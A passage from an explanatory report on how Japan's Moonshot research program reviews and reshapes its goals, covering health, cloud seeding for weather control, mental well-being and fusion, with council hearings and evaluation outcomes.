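| 2 (early prediction of disease) | Continued, November 2025 | Themes ranked by priority; no count given |
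| 3 (AI robots) | Continued, November 2025 | Eleven projects replaced by 14 |
| 4 (resource circulation) | Continued, June 2024 | At least two failed a stage-gate; 11 remain |
| 5 (food) | Continued, June 2024 | Ten cut to eight in fiscal 2021 |
| 6 (quantum computer) | Continued, November 2025 | Portfolio rebuilt; no count given |

Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, would rather link projects than end them. He told the April 2025 hearing that directors commonly drop managers after the first phase, but that he had spent two years in "survival" meetings pressing his managers to find work they could only do together. The results include joint research on brain interfaces through which patients with the nerve disease ALS could speak fluently and move objects. The outside evaluators rated Goal 1 well above expectations, and CSTI raised its targets. But when a council member asked in March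 2026 how much more productive avatars would be than ordinary robots, Hagita had no figures yet.

Researchers under Goal 2 have found an early marker for pancreatic cancer. Goal 2 now separates themes that could reach practical use around 2030 from longer-term research, and is shifting resources between them.

For Goal 6, the evaluators found results in line with expectations, although foreign teams had moved ahead in testing error correction on real machines. In the new portfolio, five types of quantum computer compete, and four shared projects cover theory, software, networks and applications. None of the five types has been eliminated so far. All are supposed to demonstrate error correction by June 2028, even though the director, Masahiro Kitagawa, estimates that the semiconductor type is about ten years behind the superconducting one.

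NEDO was stricter with Goal 4. In fiscal 2024 it held a stage-gate, a scheduled review in which projects must qualify for further support, and then made all those that passed compete with one another. Two projects that failed got a year to find other uses for their results, and one of them has contributed to a start-up. They are numbered 4 and 16 in NEDO's list, which suggests that the goal once had at least 16 projects and that five or more are no longer part of it.

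In its 2024 decision on Goal 5, CSTI asked for flexible changes to the portfolio and more dialogue with consumers and farmers. The director, Kazuhiro Chiba, then gave all eight projects until the end of fiscal 2026 to become self-supporting or show how they would. Halfway through, outside evaluators thought most of them still lacked a realistic business plan.

### Do the reviews bind?

Seven goals, including Goal 7, have now had a fifth-year review, and the Cabinet Office calendar shows that all seven continued. This does not prove that the reviews are weak, since all seven may have deserved to continue. The timing of the 2025 decisions is stronger evidence. JST's final evaluation panel for Goal 3 met on 27 November, the day before CSTI decided. CSTI met on a Friday evening under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and had four goals to decide on. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the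 Cabinet Office minutes. The Cabinet Office had already scheduled the sixth year of research to begin the following Monday.

Preparations for Goal 6 had gone even further. According to JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業（ムーンショット目標6、9、10）におけるプロジェクトマネージャーの決定について* (2025), the agency had chosen 17 new managers for Goals 6, 9 and 10 by 6 October, more than seven weeks before CSTI decided whether Goal 6 would continue. Hardly anyone can have expected CSTI to end it. But CSTI's expert members had questioned the directors at length months earlier, so the short meeting confirmed a judgement that others had largely made.

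The Strategy Promotion Council does not always get the information it needs for a tough review either. In March 2026 NEDO told it that a machine for Goal 4 had captured 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day from the air at the Osaka Expo, as planned. Members asked about the cost, which NEDO said was confidential. Takaaki Umezawa, a member from the business world, said he could not tell what the 300 kilograms meant without knowing the remaining technical hurdles and how far costs had to fall. NEDO offered to consider what it could send him. The council had held part of an earlier discussion of Goal 4 in private, according to the Cabinet Office agenda *ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議（第15回、懇談会）議事次第* (2024).

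The argument that the reviews have real consequences rests on what happened to the projects. Goal 3 officially continued, but it lost its director, its eleven projects and its old targets for 2030. Goal 4 dropped projects at its stage-gate, and AMED ended one project under Goal 7 after an outside evaluation, moving five of its researchers to other teams, according to the Cabinet Office minutes of 13 March 2026.

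There is also a good reason to cut individual projects rather than whole goals. Five years of research can show that a particular method, team or machine is not working, but it can rarely show that a goal describing society decades from now is impossible. Ending a whole goal would also end the projects that were doing well, which a portfolio should prevent.

This second case is the stronger of the two for Goals 3 and 4, but it is weak for Goal 1, where nothing has stopped. Even for Goal 3, the main pressure came from foreign competition and JST itself, seven months before CSTI decided. The fifth-year review gave the overhaul political backing and a list of conditions, but it has not yet shown that CSTI would end a goal against the wishes of the agency running it. Since Goal 3 received a lukewarm rating and then more money, other directors have little reason to fear that their goal will lose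 its funding after a poor evaluation.

Goal 5 is a clearer test because its eight projects have until March 2027 to meet Chiba's condition. BRAIN replaced him as director in April 2026, so someone else will have to enforce it. The Cabinet Office has scheduled the next Strategy Promotion Council meeting, on Goals 3 and 5, for 9 December 2026.

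## The goals added later: health, weather, mental well-being and fusion

### A separate authority for health

The Headquarters for Healthcare Policy, the government body in charge of medical research strategy, set the health goal, Goal 7, in July 2020. The Headquarters, not CSTI, has the power to end it. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guidelines for Operation and Evaluation of the Moonshot R&D Program* (2020), the Headquarters sets and changes health goals after an expert panel has discussed them, and decides in the fifth year whether the work continues. Most of the other rules match those for the rest of the program.

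The guidelines don't explain the split. The most likely reason is that medical research in Japan already had its own national strategy and funding agency. The split creates some overlap, because CSTI's Goal 2 also covers predicting and preventing disease. More than ten researchers now work on both Goal 2 and Goal 7. In March 2026, a member of the Strategy Promotion Council asked what this cooperation had achieved. Toshio Hirano, the director of Goal 7, replied that he knew of no outstanding joint result so far, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

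The earlier date, 2040, has no official explanation either, but a 2050 target would have come late for the problems behind the goal. The Cabinet Office draft of Goal 7 warned that one person in five would be working in health or care by 2035, and that demand would rise sharply in the cities while hospitals and care homes withdrew from the countryside.

### Ten projects and a ten-year gap

Hirano is an immunologist who discovered interleukin 6, a protein that helps drive inflammation. He has built Goal 7 around chronic inflammation, which the body fails to switch off and which contributes to many diseases of old age. AMED's *Tell Us More About Moonshot Goal #7, PD HIRANO!* (2026) describes ten projects on this theme. Kenya Honda at Keio University is working out the structure and function of 20,000 substances made by gut bacteria. Masaomi Nangaku at the University of Tokyo wants to monitor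 health at home by analysing the gases that skin gives off. Haruhiko Koseki at the research institute RIKEN is trying to turn cancerous tissue back into normal tissue.

Another project revives artificial hibernation, an idea that had disappeared from the goals in January 2020. Masashi Yanagisawa, who studies sleep and hibernation at the University of Tsukuba, hopes to have the basic technology for inducing it in macaque monkeys by 2030. Doctors could one day use it to gain time for patients with severe injuries. The text of Goal 7 doesn't mention hibernation, but its broad wording leaves a director room to pursue it.

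Outside evaluators assessed the eight older projects in August 2025, and AMED ended one of them. The Strategy Promotion Council discussed the results on 6 October in a meeting scheduled for 45 minutes (Cabinet Office, *第17回 ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議（懇談会）議事次第*, 2025). On 28 November, the Headquarters continued Goal 7 with six conditions, and CSTI continued four other goals. The conditions for Goal 7 require AMED, among other things, to set targets to reach by the eighth year, deal with the ethical and legal problems of controlling ageing, and try to estimate the research's effect on healthy life expectancy.

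People in Japan spend an average of about ten years in poor health at the end of their lives, and a council member pointed out that this period has hardly changed in two decades. Hirano wants to bring it close to zero. In March 2026 he quoted health ministry estimates that preventing all cancer and all dementia would add an average of 2.64 healthy years, though he was not sure the estimates were well founded. He put this at about three-tenths of the time spent in poor health.

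By his own figures, preventing all cancer would give men 2.78 more healthy years but about four more years of life, so they would spend over a year longer in poor health. Hirano acknowledged that people spared from cancer would live long enough to develop heart disease or dementia, and said that working out the net effect would be a large research project in itself. Tsuguya Fukui, a physician on the council, thought the 2040 target would be very difficult to meet because the research was still so basic. He suggested bringing in epidemiologists and statisticians. AMED should probably do at least that, since the goal promises people a life free of health worries until they are 100.

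Treating people before they are ill also raises an ethical problem. A drug's side effects are easier to justify in a patient than in a healthy person who might never have developed the disease. Hirano told the council that when doctors should step in would become a serious question. AMED has an adviser on ethical, legal and social issues and now plans regular meetings between the adviser and the projects. Hirano admitted that these meetings had been on the agenda for some time.

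Takaaki Umezawa, the business member who had questioned NEDO about carbon capture, urged the government to give Goal 7 more money and projects. But AMED already holds far more money for the goal than it spends, so a lack of funds is not currently limiting it.

### Controlling the weather

Goals 8 and 9 came from proposals by teams of younger researchers, whereas the first six started with a council of prominent figures. CSTI adopted Goals 8 and 9 in September 2021.

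Goal 8 is to weaken typhoons and heavy rain, or to change when and where they strike. Its researchers treat storm damage as the product of the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Flood defences and evacuation deal with exposure and vulnerability, so the researchers concentrate on the hazard. By its tenth year, the program should have shown in computer simulations that intervention can reduce damage, and should have started outdoor experiments.

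Two projects work on heavy rain and two on typhoons. Their main tool is cloud seeding, in which aircraft drop material into clouds to encourage or suppress rainfall. In one simulation, two aircraft spread dry ice along set routes for 1.4 hours and cut the heaviest rainfall by 18 percent. Seeding also changed the track or strength of simulated typhoons if it began before or soon after they formed. But it required so much material over such a wide area that the researchers are now looking for a more efficient method.

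JST considered the rain result good enough to start outdoor tests years ahead of schedule. In January 2026 researchers made four flights over Toyama Bay, on the Sea of Japan coast, and dropped up to 30 kilograms of dry ice each time. They did not fly when the wind was blowing towards land or when forecasters expected heavy snow. They were testing whether they could hit the right cloud, whether the dry ice had the right grain size, and whether the crew and the ground stations could work together. JST reported broadly good results. The amounts of dry ice were deliberately too small to affect the surroundings, so the flights do not show that seeding can weaken a real downpour.

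The main objection is that rain kept away from one place may fall on another. Residents raised this at public briefings in Toyama, and JST's representative, Matsuo, agreed that seeding could cause rain where nobody intended it. The program's response is to improve its forecasts and draw up rules for when to intervene. It has published principles for responsible research, but in March 2026 it was still only considering how to compensate people for unexpected damage.

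They will be hard to write, because nobody can observe what a seeded cloud would have done if left alone. If a village floods after a flight, the best evidence of the cause will probably be a simulation, possibly one run by the people who sent the aircraft. Compensating everyone in the affected area without requiring proof of cause would avoid this dispute but could be very expensive.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that seeding works. An 18 percent reduction could easily fall within the ordinary variation between storms, so researchers would need many comparable flights, with and without seeding. Umezawa asked JST to consider dozens of experiments a year. He contrasted Waymo, the American company whose self-driving cars collect data all year, with Japanese trials that take place once or twice a year and mainly attract news coverage. He also suggested that flights over the bay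 hardly needed local consent.

Umezawa is right about the number of flights but less convincing on consent, because the residents feared that the rain would fall outside the area the researchers intended. Matsuo replied that JST also wanted more flights but had to win over local governments first. He could not yet say how often the weather would be suitable for intervention, or in what share of those cases intervention would help. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a working method would be worth its cost.

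### Measuring and changing states of mind

Goal 9 is about peace of mind and vitality. One of its two targets for 2050 is technology that helps individuals reach a richer state of mind. The other is about relations between people, and is to have services that greatly increase empathy and creativity in wide use around the world. The Program Director is Seiji Kumagai, a professor at Kyoto University. The visions of future society in Kumagai (2026) include communication that does not rely on language and a society where people can safely share all their information, including what is in their minds.

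The seven projects are more practical. Hishimoto's group, which works towards a society without child abuse, depression or suicide, looks for biological traces of severe distress. It found unusual patterns of DNA methylation, chemical tags that affect how genes work, in groups linked to abuse and suicide, and replicated the finding. It also found that the biological ageing seen in depression, which such tags can measure, is reversible with care. JST hopes this will lead to a blood test that identifies children who cannot tell anyone what is happening to them.

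Hosoda's group studies child-rearing that involves trusted people other than the parents. It has built prototype software that uses logs from a social media app to show how a group is functioning, which might help members adjust their behaviour.

Until recently each project collected its own data. In 2026 they began to combine their methods, starting with about 2,000 people and a smaller group of 200 who all take the same set of measurements. If this works, the next round will cover about 13,000. The researchers are also developing a "well-going" index, meant to measure both a person's current happiness and their drive towards it. Research institutes in Germany and the Netherlands have shown interest in joint work.

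Tomokazu Nambu, the council member from Sumitomo, asked whether the mental well-being goal was to help people who were mentally ill or to make society as a whole happier. He found the second idea frightening if politics became involved. Koga, who spoke for JST, answered that the goal is for everyone. Some projects start with people who are depressed or under great stress, and another studies Olympic athletes, because differences show up more clearly in extreme cases. To prevent misuse, the program has written an ethics guideline under which researchers should respect human rights and consider social unfairness.

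The guideline only partly answers Nambu's concern, because it is for researchers and he was worried about what a government might do with their results later. An employer or a school could misuse the results too. The same technology could let people calm themselves or let somebody else keep them calm, and these are very different uses. Legislators or regulators would have to set rules on who may use such tools, and on whom.

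Valid consent is also harder to obtain here than in most medical research. Parents normally decide whether a child has a blood test, but in the cases this test is meant to find, a parent may be the abuser. One member of a group cannot properly consent to the use of app logs on behalf of the others. Mutsuko Hatano, a member of CSTI, worried instead that strict rules on personal data would hold the research back, and asked whether JST would press for looser ones. Koga said that the guideline had to strike a delicate balance and that he had no specific change to propose.

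### The review of Goals 8 and 9

Both goals complete their fifth year in March 2027. The Cabinet Office schedule called for JST's outside evaluators to review the technical side in April 2026 and each program as a whole in June. The results then went to the Strategy Promotion Council on 14 July and were due to go to CSTI's expert members on 23 July. A second hearing was due in September or October, followed by a decision on the future of both goals at a full CSTI meeting between October and December. No decision had appeared by early December.

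CSTI's instructions are to judge progress towards the goal as a whole rather than the success of single projects, and to compare the work with the best abroad. Progress is easier to show for Goal 8, which started outdoor trials years early, than for Goal 9. The plan for Goal 9 called for the first tests in limited real-life settings in 2026 and small-scale demonstrations by 2031, but its researchers are still working out how to measure the peace of mind it is supposed to increase. CSTI will have to make its decision before the larger study can show whether a common measure is possible.

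### Fusion and the national strategy

The government adopted its first national fusion strategy in 2023, when Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, was the minister for science policy. The supplementary budget for that fiscal year then included money for fusion as the new Moonshot Goal 10, and research began in fiscal 2024.

Since June 2025 the strategy has aimed to demonstrate electricity generation from fusion in the 2030s, well before the Moonshot date of 2050. Zensho Yoshida, the director of Goal 10, warns that a machine built mainly to be early may be smaller and less advanced than the one Japan had planned, and so worth less than its foreign rivals. ITER, the international experimental reactor, illustrates the risk of moving slowly. It has taken decades and trillions of yen, and its builders can hardly change design choices made 20 years ago.

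Yoshida chose three projects for Goal 10 in fiscal 2024 and seven in fiscal 2025. Five of the ten develop tools that many types of reactor could use, and the other five each follow a particular route to fusion, so that the tools have users. Goal 10 does not build a reactor of its own. One early result is a way of checking superconducting wire at very low temperatures without touching or damaging it. The program is meant to verify its basic principles by the third year and show by the fifth that they can work in practice. In the tenth year it is meant to hand the finished technology to industry or to the national reactor project.

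Yoshida's strategy is for Japan to own parts that every fusion company will need. He told the council that many start-ups, including the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, built their plans around powerful magnets and gave the impression that little else was required. A fusion power plant also needs materials that withstand extreme heat, and equipment to breed and handle tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel. He suspects that foreign start-ups that say they have high hopes for Japan may want it as a subcontractor. Some of the technology, such as superconductors for aircraft and compact neutron sources for medicine, could also earn money before any fusion power plant exists.

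This plan is reasonable for a country that is unlikely to win a race on spending alone, but it depends on testing the parts in real conditions. Hatano asked several times when and on which machine that would happen. Yoshida expected the technical prospects to be clear by 2029 and industry to join fully after that, but he did not name a machine. Goal 10 reaches its tenth year around 2034, and by then the designers of a plant for the 2030s will have made most of their choices. Unless the program's best results reach those designers much earlier, the results may only help the next plant.

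An official in charge of fusion policy told the March 2026 meeting that the government would include Goal 10 in its roadmap for the 2030s. Fusion is also one of the 17 fields in Takaichi's growth strategy, and the economy ministry has joined the government's fusion team. CSTI will review Goal 10 in fiscal 2029, according to the Cabinet Office calendar. By then, the goal's future may depend more on the national fusion project than on the goal's own results.

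### Joint research without a new goal

The program can also take up a subject without adding a goal. It supports AI-ENGAGE, a joint research scheme with the United States, Australia and India on AI in farming. The scheme gives Japanese researchers the foreign partners that ImPACT lacked, and CSTI does not have to set and review an eleventh goal.
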